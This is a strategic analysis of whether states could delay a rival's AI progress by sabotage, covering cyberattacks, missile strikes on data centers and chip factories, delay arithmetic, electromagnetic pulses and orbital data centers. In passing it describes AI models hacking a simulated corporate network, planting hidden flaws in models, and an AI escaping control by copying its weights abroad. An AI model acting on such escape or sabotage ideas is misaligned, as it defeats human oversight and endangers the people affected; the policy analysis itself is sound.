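An attacker may also not know whether the sabotage worked. Satellites can usually show whether a building survived a missile strike, although governments disagreed widely about the damage at Fordow. Outsiders could estimate Stuxnet's effect only because IAEA inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. No such inspectors visit AI developers, so the attacker would need spies or continued access to the network.

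Misjudging whether sabotage had worked would be dangerous in either direction. Barzashka argued that Iran was free to progress quietly because the world believed it had suffered a major setback. A state that wrongly thought it had crippled a rival's AI might likewise relax too soon. A more frightened state might wrongly assume its sabotage had failed and turn to missiles.

Delaney suggests that sabotage could succeed even if the victim recovers its systems. China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or only claim to have done so. The United States might then be unable to trust the model for military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. Sanger says Stuxnet had a similar effect. He told WGBH that Iran fired staff and took centrifuges offline while it tried to work out what was wrong, and that an official had said one aim was to make the Iranians feel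 stupid.

Doubt about whether a model had been sabotaged would probably slow its use in weapons more than it slowed research. Researchers can check an AI's mathematical proof or test the code it writes, but a general can't safely find out in battle whether an AI has a hidden flaw. Anyone can claim to have sabotaged a model, so the victim might ignore the claim unless the attacker proved that it had been inside the network. A government that thought it was in a race for survival might use a model it suspected was sabotaged anyway. If the attacker mainly feared that the rival would lose control of its AI, planting hidden flaws in that AI could make the danger worse.

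### What AI had changed by late 2026

By late 2026, AI could do much of the skilled work that once made cyberattacks slow and expensive. The AI Security Institute is the British government body that tests frontier models. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, without human help, had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built.

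The network, called Zero Energy, imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it has something in common with an AI developer's. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute had left a deliberate weakness in its earlier networks for models to find, but it put none in this one. The results were:

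| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

No model had completed the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The Astra models also behaved in new ways in these tests, forming hypotheses about the network, running experiments and building their own tools.

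Some of the test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, though a government with its own model could do the same. A setup error also gave the models more access than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and that no security staff were watching it. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, may have made the task harder.

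The absence of defenders matters greatly for covert sabotage, because an intruder who wants to spoil a training run may have to stay unnoticed for weeks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that AI was improving more slowly at hiding than at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 percent of its tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51 percent for the older model.

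Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict the AI Security Institute's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, because a model can meet one of the threshold's two definitions by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy was hardened in the sense that it followed many standard defensive practices. A national AI project expecting attack by another great power would presumably be better defended.

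### Attack against defense

In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using AI to exploit familiar kinds of weakness faster and more cheaply.

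Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He said the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). He still expected many more incidents, because organizations had tolerated old weaknesses for too long. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

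AI developers should be better able than most organizations to keep hackers out, because they have money and skilled engineers and can use their best models to find flaws in their own systems before anyone else has those models. A rival would be most frightened when the leading developer's AI was far ahead, but that is also when the rival's hacking tools would be weakest relative to the leader's defenses. A power station that supplies the developer may have none of these advantages, so hackers might still interrupt a site by attacking its power supply, even if they couldn't enter its training systems. If AI did help them get in, the owner could still restore any backup they couldn't reach.

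### How secure should an AI developer be?

The best-known scale for AI developers' security comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It defines five levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
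- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop most of those states' top-priority operations.

Nevo and colleagues judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would take years of work with help from national security agencies. The scale rates protection against theft, but tampering with a model requires similar access, so it is also a rough guide to protection against covert sabotage. It is a weaker guide to protection against power cuts, which hackers can cause without entering the developer's network.

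Delaney advises against level 5 for people who favor MAIM over an American race to superintelligence. Without it, rivals could see more of what an AI project was doing and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would be less likely to turn to physical attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that deterrence would depend on missiles if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage. Delaney suggests that people who prefer an American race should harden data centers instead.

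Weak security also helps thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect model weights from such groups, even though their deterrence scheme relies on AI projects remaining open to sabotage. Level 4 security could in principle achieve both aims by keeping criminals out while leaving great powers a way in. But as AI makes skilled hacking easier, criminals may become able to do what only states could do before, and it would then be hard to keep them out without also keeping out states.

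Moving to level 5 could itself be dangerous. A rival about to lose its access might sabotage the project while it still could, or might assume the worst about a project it could no longer watch. Before the move, the developer's government could reduce that risk by offering the rival another way to check on the project, such as the AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

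## How many sites would have to be hit, and how long would the delay last?

Even if an attacker defeated every defense at one data center, the rival would still have the rest of its compute, and factories would keep adding to it. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much compute survives and how quickly new chips arrive, as well as on what happens at any single site.

### How concentrated compute is, and how fast it grows

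Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware behind AI, covers 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers themselves). The largest has 1.246 gigawatts, about 8 percent of the total. Most of the sites are in the United States, and some are still under construction.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites held 46 percent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest is probably at smaller sites, because Epoch AI mostly looks for large ones and warns that it may miss many below 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September the group covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding 13 sites by December raised the share by only two points, although total compute also grew over that period.

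These figures suggest that an attacker would have to hit many sites to destroy nearly all of the United States' AI compute. Since 2022, 72 percent of new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even if all 99 sites were American, an assumption that favors the attacker, destroying every one would remove 46/72 of American AI compute, or about 64 percent. The interval is wide, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

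China has less AI infrastructure to destroy. A large Huawei data center that Epoch studied in November has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest site. But Epoch's coverage is less complete outside the United States, so its list can't be used to count Chinese targets.

An attacker might try to cripple only the leading developer, not all of the country's compute. That should take fewer strikes, but the attacker would have to know which sites the developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use. But developers rent much of their compute from other companies, so it is often secret which developer uses a given data center.

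The target list also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Total capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If that figure is right, more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

The biggest sites are becoming a larger share of total computing capacity, which helps the attacker. The record capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, faster than the total has grown. Vogt and Kollars consider a future in which much of the economy depends on "a few dozen" very large campuses. But developers can take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years.

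### A model of strikes on compute

A 2026 model estimates how much time an attacker could gain by destroying compute in the United States or China. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new algorithm halves the processing needed to train a given AI model, effective compute doubles. The 2026 model sets a level of effective compute that would be enough to train a superintelligence, or an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. It calculates when a country would reach that level with and without an attack.

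The forecasts of chip growth and of how quickly algorithms improve come from other researchers. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming restrictions partly cut off its imports, smuggling and use of rented chips abroad. The country under attack is also assumed to keep racing and to spend whatever it takes to stay on its original construction schedule.

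That last assumption is unfavorable to the attacker, because private investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new data centers after missiles had destroyed the old ones, as the model's author acknowledges. But a government that considered AI vital could pay instead. Epoch estimates the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two-thirds of it for servers and networks. Replacing all 15.7 gigawatts would therefore cost about $600 billion. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks already amounted to 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, so a great power could probably pay for the replacements if there were enough chips to buy.

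The model groups the attacks into three sizes:

| Scale of attack | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the rival's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50–90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | The main advanced chip factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip factories together | A similar peak, and attacks stay useful until later |
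| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delays |

Strikes on data centers alone work poorly because most of the compute a growing project will use does not exist yet. Strikes on chip factories work better for the same reason, but they become less effective as the rival nears its goal, because by then it has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both addresses this problem because a rival that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones again.

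The author conservatively estimates that such an attack would involve several dozen targets, counting both data centers and factories. Each target might need more than one strike, because a large site can have several halls and power connections. Epoch, for example, can count buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as a single data center. The estimate may also be low for an attack on the United States, if Epoch's 99 sites together hold less than two-thirds of American compute.

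The model's main result is a delay of roughly one to five years, but its estimates for attacks in the last year before superintelligence never exceed three years. The wider range includes earlier attacks, which can cause longer delays by doing lasting damage to chip supply. By the time of a late attack, the rival has plenty of chips and its algorithms are improving fast.

The best time to strike is years before superintelligence, when there is little evidence that the rival will ever build it. By the time the evidence is strong enough to persuade a government to risk war, an attack would have to hit more sites and would cause a shorter delay.

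The five-year figure is not very reliable. It depends on forecasts of chip supply, algorithms and how much AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has tested any of these forecasts in a war. The finding that new supply undoes one-time damage is more reliable because it follows from simple arithmetic.

### Why destroying more may gain little time

This illustrative calculation is separate from the 2026 model. Suppose that a country's compute doubles every *T* months and that it has 1 unit just before an attack. Without the attack, it would have 2^(*t*/*T*) units after *t* months. If the attack destroys a share *f* of the existing compute but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country has 2^(*t*/*T*) − *f* units instead.

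If the rival needs *K* times its compute before the attack to reach its goal, it would normally get there after *T* × log2(*K*) months. After the attack it needs *T* × log2(*K* + *f*) months. The delay is the difference:

delay = *T* × log2(1 + *f*/*K*).

With *T* at nine months, destroying 90 percent of the compute of a rival that is about to reach its goal (*K* = 1) delays it by 8.3 months. Destroying all of the compute delays it by 9.0 months, about three weeks more. If the rival still needs four times as much compute as it had, destroying 90 percent delays it by only 2.6 months.

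The answer changes if growth depends on what survives. A developer might pay for new chips with the income from its old ones, for example. If compute still doubles every *T* months but starts from the surviving share, 1 − *f*, the delay is

delay = *T* × log2(1 / (1 − *f*)).

The same formula applies if an attacker destroys a share *f* of the existing compute and then the same share of everything added later. In this case, destroying 90 percent causes a delay of 30 months, and destroying 99 percent causes a delay of 60 months.

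| Share destroyed | New supply continues, *K* = 1 | New supply continues, *K* = 4 | Growth depends on what survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.3 months | 1.5 months | 9 months |
| 90 percent | 8.3 months | 2.6 months | 30 months |
| 99 percent | 8.9 months | 2.9 months | 60 months |
| 100 percent | 9.0 months | 2.9 months | No limit |

This arithmetic leaves out algorithms and treats every chip as equally useful, but it shows when a more destructive weapon would be worth having. If factories kept delivering chips, a nuclear weapon that destroyed 99 percent of the rival's compute instead of 90 percent would add less than three weeks to the delay. If the rival could not replace its losses, it would add two and a half years.

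To delay a rival at the threshold by Delaney's six months, an attacker would have to destroy about 59 percent of the rival's compute, which may be possible with conventional weapons. A single attack on data centers could not cause a two-year delay with any weapon, nuclear or not. The attacker would also have to cut off the supply of new chips or attack repeatedly. On these assumptions, *p* nuclear and *p* conventional would both be zero for a two-year delay from a single attack, and so would the gap between them in the earlier inequality.

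### Reaching enough sites

A large number of sites could give nuclear weapons a different kind of advantage. If an attacker has to succeed at nearly all of them, a small difference in reliability at each site adds up.

Suppose a rival divides its compute equally among 30 sites and the attacker wants to destroy at least 27 of them. If each conventional strike has an 80 percent chance of destroying its site, independently of the others, the attacker has about a 12 percent chance of success. If each nuclear strike has a 95 percent chance, the attacker's chance of success is about 94 percent.

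But an attacker with enough conventional missiles could strike each site twice. If each strike has an 80 percent chance of success and the two are independent, the attacker has a 96 percent chance of destroying any given site and a 97 percent chance of destroying at least 27 of the 30 sites. Those 60 conventional strikes would do slightly better than 30 nuclear ones. In practice the strikes would be less independent, since an air defense that stopped the first missile might stop the second. Even so, the main advantage of nuclear weapons here is that the attacker would need fewer missiles, which would matter to a state with few conventional weapons of the necessary range. Such a state might also consider an electromagnetic pulse, which could affect many sites at once.

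An attacker that destroyed fewer than 27 sites could still cause almost as long a delay. If chip supply continued, destroying 24 of the 30 sites would delay a rival at the threshold by 7.6 months, compared with 8.3 months for 27.

The model's author considers a pre-emptive Chinese attack on American compute almost infeasible, because China would have more sites to destroy than the United States would and less ability to reach them. The United States has better weapons for such an attack, but it is ahead in AI and so has less reason to launch one.

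### Chip factories

Ten or fewer factories, most of them owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, make the world's most advanced AI chips and package them with memory. According to the 2026 model, destroying these plants would probably remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years, even if the suppliers of their tools and memory chips escaped damage. China's main producer of advanced chips is SMIC.

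Chip factories affect the delay more directly than data centers do. If they all stopped for two years and then resumed their original schedule, the rival would lose those two years on top of the delays in the middle columns of the table. An attacker would hardly need nuclear weapons to stop them for that long, because they are large, above-ground buildings full of delicate machines that take a long time to replace. The factories in Taiwan are also within easy range of China's conventional missiles.

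China has reason to leave them alone, however, because it also relies on advanced chips made in Taiwan, including smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 study which found that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study covers the economy as a whole, so the ratio for AI could differ.

An attack on factories alone would also preserve the American lead. If chip deliveries stopped everywhere tomorrow, the United States would have about seven times as much AI compute as China, judging by where chips have gone since 2022. China would have to destroy American data centers as well to close the gap, and distance would again be a problem. Attacking the factories would bring Taiwan and its partners into the conflict.

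The United States can reduce China's chip supply without an attack by tightening export controls. These controls work slowly and some restricted goods get through, but they carry much less risk than bombing SMIC. They also make a strike on Chinese factories less valuable, since some of the chips lost in a strike would never have reached Chinese developers anyway.

### What the rival can do with the remainder

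A government that loses most of its data centers can reassign other users' surviving chips to its best AI developer. The 2026 model assumes that the leading developer would receive 90 percent of all surviving compute and any built later, and would use it only for research and training. Before the attack, that developer used 37 percent of its compute to serve customers.

Suppose that before the attack the developer had 20 percent of the country's compute and used 63 percent of that for research and training, or 12.6 percent of the national total. If the attacker destroys half of the country's compute and pooling gives the developer 90 percent of what survives, the developer has 45 percent of the original total for research and training, more than three times as much as before. The attacker would have to destroy about 86 percent of the country's compute just to leave the developer no better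 off than before the attack.

In the 2026 model, pooling nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on chip supply alone, pooling can leave the leading developer further ahead than it would have been without the attack. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan might therefore speed up American AI if it frightened the US government into pooling.

In practice, pooling would be slower and messier than that. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and software written for one kind often needs changes to run well on another. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces would lose computing power they use. Pooling can also help only once. A government that had already given most of its chips to one project would have no such reserve, so an attack would do more harm.

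The rival could also spread a training run over many sites. *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. Developers do this mainly because they need more power than one place can supply, but it would also make an attack harder. If a run used ten equal sites and lost one, the developer could go back to its last saved copy and continue with 90 percent of the chips. Dispersal slows training because distant sites exchange data more slowly, but better training methods are reducing the slowdown.

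Copied weights also limit the damage. If a copy exists elsewhere, a strike on data centers delays the rival's next model but leaves it with its latest one. The surviving chips can run that model, though for fewer users or with fewer copies working at once. If the model is already good at AI research, the most valuable use of the remaining chips might be to run it as a researcher. An attacker that waited for proof of this ability would be too late to remove it by striking data centers.

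Better algorithms would make up for some of the lost chips. If no new chips arrived and algorithms doubled each chip's useful output every *T* months, the second delay formula would apply. With a doubling time of nine months, a rival left with 10 percent of its compute would need 30 months to recover its old effective compute.

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a strike would also slow algorithmic progress. The size of this effect is one of the largest uncertainties in any estimate of the delay. If new ideas come mainly from large experiments, losing 90 percent of the chips would be crippling. If they come mainly from thinking, whether by people or by AI, progress could continue at close to its old pace. In either case, the attacker can't undo discoveries the rival has already made.

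### Osirak and the danger of speeding a program up

Pooling is one way an attack could make a rival's AI project more determined and better funded. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from Iraq. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs.

The strike succeeded in the narrow sense that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the program using Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the attack had made the wider danger worse. Iraq's work toward a weapon had been hesitant and poorly organized, but after the attack Saddam Hussein backed a secret uranium enrichment program with far more money and staff. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, said in 2003 that the number of people involved had grown from 400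 to 7,000. Hamza was unreliable on other matters, so his exact numbers may be wrong.

Osirak was also a poor source of plutonium for a secret program. French technicians worked there and international inspectors visited it, so Iraq would have struggled to divert material unnoticed. By destroying the reactor, Israel may therefore have encouraged Iraq to pursue a more dangerous route to a bomb.

Defenders of the strike can point out that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. Nobody knows what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. Not every bombed state responds as Iraq did. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have started another.

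Iraq could speed up a lot because its effort before 1981 was small. American AI companies are already spending as fast as they can get chips and power, so an attack might not raise their spending much, but it could change who controls the money and what they use it for. The 2026 model's author expects a country under attack to move its AI work into hardened sites under military or intelligence control, and to concentrate on abilities that would help it defeat the attacker. That work would also be harder to watch, so the attacker would know less about when to strike next.

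### Can an attack that only buys time deter a rival?

MAIM is meant to discourage a race before anyone has to attack, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the threat would be strong enough. Under mutual assured destruction, each side could be almost certain that retaliation would succeed. An attacker of AI projects can't be that certain, because the rival can rebuild its data centers, move its training elsewhere or spread it out. A threat to attack is less believable if both sides know that the attack may fail.

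They also doubt that a rival would know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may look serious enough to justify a war. The state that is behind may also not need to attack, because it could steal the leader's model or protect its own nuclear forces well enough to keep its rival from dominating it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so it should not be held to the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that the rival does not need to know who was responsible, since the prospect of sabotage by someone can be enough to discourage it. They add that mutual assured destruction itself has survived many departures from the theory.

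They propose treating fully automated AI research as the signal to act, and argue that even a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

The reply deals well with retaliation and attribution, but not with the chance that an attack fails. That chance is a problem for a pre-emptive strike too, because a rival that keeps enough compute will carry on and will now have a reason to hurry. An anonymous commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay mostly defends MAIM but concedes that doubts about whether sabotage would work make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter suggests that states could agree to keep their compute concentrated and exposed so that each could still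 stop the other, though each would have a strong incentive to disperse its compute.

According to the 2026 model, a late attack would leave states at most three years to set up the verification that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for. The model's author doubts that this time would help much, because a government that had just lost its data centers to missiles would have little trust in the attacker, and inspections imposed by force would give it a strong incentive to cheat.

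## Could an electromagnetic pulse, a faster strike or an explosion in space do what precise strikes cannot?

An attacker that can't hit dozens of data centers one by one might want a weapon that affects all of them at once. A nuclear explosion high above a country might do this through its electromagnetic pulse, and the attacker would not need to know where the data centers were. In 2017 North Korea's state news agency claimed that the country's hydrogen bomb could be used for such an attack, according to the EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017). The US Congress first created this commission in 2001 to study the danger.

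### The three parts of the pulse

The explosion releases gamma rays, which interact with the atmosphere to create an intense burst of electromagnetic energy. Engineers divide the burst into three parts. The figures below come mainly from *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit whose members include most American utilities.

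| Part | Strength | Timing | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (E1) | Up to 50,000 volts per meter | Peaks within billionths of a second | Electronics, directly or through cables |
| Intermediate (E2) | About 100 volts per meter | Up to about 10 milliseconds | Little, since it resembles nearby lightning |
| Late (E3) | Tens of volts per kilometer | One second to several minutes | Power grids with long lines |

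E1 reaches everything within line of sight of the explosion. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* describes an explosion 200 kilometers up that could affect a circle of about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States. The pulse would be much weaker in some parts of the circle than in others. A circle that size over the middle of the country would also cover parts of Canada and Mexico.

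E3 is far weaker, but its effect builds up along a power line. At 35 volts per kilometer, a 200-kilometer line picks up 7,000 volts. The resulting currents can overheat transformers or make the grid's voltage collapse. Solar storms have a similar effect, and one in March 1989 left about 6 million people in Quebec without power for several hours.

### How long the power would stay off

Delaney's claim that a few such explosions could set AI back by years assumes very widespread damage to the grid and electronics. He reports this as the general view and does not work it out himself. The EMP Commission supports him, since it thought a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer.

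EPRI reached a milder conclusion in 2019, after a three-year study with more than 60 utilities. It found that E3 could black out several states but would probably not cause immediate, widespread damage to transformers, and it found no support for the idea of a national blackout lasting months or years. Horton (2019) explained in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* that recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had protected their substations' electronics against E1. Without that protection, EPRI expected damaged electronics to slow the recovery significantly, but did not say by how much. Few utilities had installed it. By November 2020, EPRI was running trials of it at 19 substations and had finished one.

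Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the strength of E3. EPRI used Los Alamos National Laboratory's figure of 35 volts per kilometer. The commission recommended planning for 85, based on measurements from two Soviet nuclear tests in 1962. The difference matters because a large transformer normally takes about a year to replace. Spares can cover the loss of a few, but a grid that loses hundreds may have to wait for factories to build new ones. The commission also wanted engineers to test large transformers until they failed, which suggests that nobody knew exactly how much they could withstand.

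The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that the grid would lack effective protection if the government relied on EPRI's conclusions. EPRI's members would have to pay for some of that protection, so they have a financial interest in a finding of limited damage. But the commission also had a position to defend, since it had been urging the government to act for years.

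EPRI's 2019 modeling makes a year-long national blackout look less likely, but it covered only the high-voltage transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said that a pulse "would hit everything" and that EPRI had not solved the whole problem. EPRI later reported preliminary signs that E1 could also cause widespread damage to the local networks that deliver power to customers. The 2019 result is therefore probably closer to a minimum estimate of the harm than to a best estimate.

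### What the pulse would do to AI chips

If the pulse cut the power but left the chips intact, AI developers could resume work once the power came back. Sites with their own power stations might restart sooner. If the pulse destroyed the chips, developers would have to replace them. By the earlier calculation, losing even every chip would delay a rival at the threshold by only about nine months, provided that factories abroad kept delivering. A delay of years would probably also require a long blackout that kept developers from installing or running the new chips.

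The best public evidence on computers is old. For the EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008), engineers exposed servers, routers and network switches to simulated pulses. Some of the equipment restarted by itself, and some needed new parts. In separate tests of equipment used by power companies, desktop computers and control terminals were the most easily damaged or disrupted. These tests long predate today's AI clusters, and no published test seems to show what E1 would do to one.

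Analysts have long disagreed about how well ordinary electronics would withstand an electromagnetic pulse. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) describes one group who thought modern commercial equipment might be surprisingly resistant. Another group thought some of the military's tests were flawed and that electronics become more vulnerable as circuits shrink. If the second group is right, the newest AI chips could be among the most vulnerable.

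Data center owners seem to have done little to prepare for an electromagnetic pulse. The Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* found that many operators had left the pulse out of their risk assessments and taken no protective measures. According to Interference Technology, computing equipment can generally withstand 10 volts per meter, and E1 can be 5,000 times as strong. That ratio probably overstates the danger, because E1 is very brief and a building may weaken it before it reaches the equipment.

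Even partial shielding could greatly reduce the damage. By the commission's "crude rule of thumb", doubling the strength of the pulse increases its damage about tenfold, so a building that halved the pulse would prevent about nine-tenths of the damage. Horton reported that substation buildings with metal on all six sides adequately protected the electronics inside. A developer could build a data center the same way, but would also have to protect the power cables and the cooling controls.

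### Other ways to get the same effect, and the cost

Non-nuclear weapons can also damage electronics with bursts of microwaves, but over a much smaller area. An attacker would have to bring one close to each data center, and at that range a drone carrying explosives could disable the site more reliably. Microwave weapons may improve. Hendrycks and colleagues include "exotic EMP devices" among the weapons that advanced AI might make possible.

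An attacker that mainly wanted a blackout could try hacking or sabotage. The EMP Commission cites US Cyber Command's view that Russia and China could already black out much of the American grid by cyberattack. It adds that physical attacks on a small number of important substations could also cause long, widespread blackouts. Neither method has been tried on that scale, and Ukraine's engineers restored power within hours of the 2015 cyberattack.

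A nuclear pulse could probably do more damage to the grid than either, but the damage would extend across a whole country. A long blackout would cut off water, food, medical care and communications. The commission warned that such a blackout could kill a large fraction of the American population through disease, starvation and the collapse of society. The attacker could not confine the damage to AI, because the same grid supplies data centers and hospitals.

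This makes the pulse a poor choice under either estimate. If EPRI is right and most chips survive, an attacker would use nuclear weapons and delay AI by perhaps weeks. If the commission is right, the attacker might delay AI by years, by causing deaths on the scale of a nuclear war. The Congressional Research Service raised the possibility that a pulse that killed no one directly might not provoke massive nuclear retaliation. That is most plausible for a short blackout, which would also do the least to stop AI. The attacker could not count on escaping retaliation, because the American military has worked hard to ensure that its nuclear forces could still operate after a pulse.

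### Half an hour against a week

A nuclear attack might also be faster than a conventional one. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and a state with enough of them could hit dozens of sites almost simultaneously. A conventional Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometers an hour, so it needs nearly two hours to cover 1,600 kilometers. The B-2s that bombed Fordow took about 18 hours to get there. A conventional campaign against dozens of well-defended sites would probably last days or weeks, because the attacker would have to deal with air defenses, check the damage and strike some sites again.

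But a conventional ballistic missile flies as fast as a nuclear one over the same distance, so a state with enough of them in range could also hit every site within an hour. Hackers already inside many networks could also attack them all at once, and Ukraine's smuggled drones hit four air bases in one day. Nuclear weapons have this advantage in speed only where the attacker has too few conventional missiles of the necessary range, as China does against much of the United States.

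How much a slow campaign would cost the attacker can be estimated. Suppose it destroys a tenth of the rival's original compute each night for ten nights. After the first night the rival has 90 percent left, after the second 80 percent, and so on. Between the first and last nights, the rival gets

0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 = 4.5 days

of work at full capacity. A simultaneous attack would have prevented this work. That is a small gain if the attacker is hoping for a delay of many months.

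The gain would be larger if the rival could immediately give most of its surviving chips to its leading developer. In the earlier example, that developer normally had 12.6 percent of the country's compute for research and training. With 90 percent of whatever survived, it could do about 32 days of its normal research during the nine days between the first and last strikes. This is an upper limit, because pooling the chips would take time and the attacker would presumably hit the leading developer's sites first.

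A month of extra research could matter if the rival was about to succeed. David Abecassis warns, for example, that an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, and an attacker that believed him might have a reason to prefer one large strike to a series of small ones. The difference between half an hour and a day would matter only if the rival was even closer to success, or if its AI could already help defend the remaining sites.

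The attacker would then need to know the rival's progress to within days, far more precisely than governments could judge Iran's after the bombing of Fordow. If it was wrong by a month, it would either strike too late or start a nuclear war over something a slower attack could have stopped.

Even half an hour may be too slow to stop the model from being copied elsewhere. Suppose its weights take up 5 terabytes and the site has a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The staff could send out a complete copy in less than seven minutes, if one was not stored elsewhere already. An AI that the attacker feared had escaped human control might have copied itself to other countries before the missiles were launched.

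Speed can also work against an attacker that wants the rival to back down, because it leaves no time to negotiate. If every site is destroyed in the first hour, the attacker has nothing left to threaten and the rival has less reason to make a deal.

### Data centers in orbit

A developer might put its chips in space to escape attacks on the ground. Companies are interested in orbital data centers mainly because satellites can get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection, but moving to orbit would also change an attacker's targets.

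Plans for orbital data centers grew quickly in 2026. On 25 November the Trump administration authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for them (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). Six days later Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). It is meant for SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites and perhaps other companies' spacecraft (Wall, *The heart of Starmind*, 2026).

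Other companies are further from that scale. Google has booked a large rocket for satellites in its own orbital computing project, according to *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin* (Jewett, 2026). The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single high-end Nvidia chip in November 2025. It raised another $250 million the following August at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (Jewett, 2026). Another startup, Orbital, plans a test mission in 2027.

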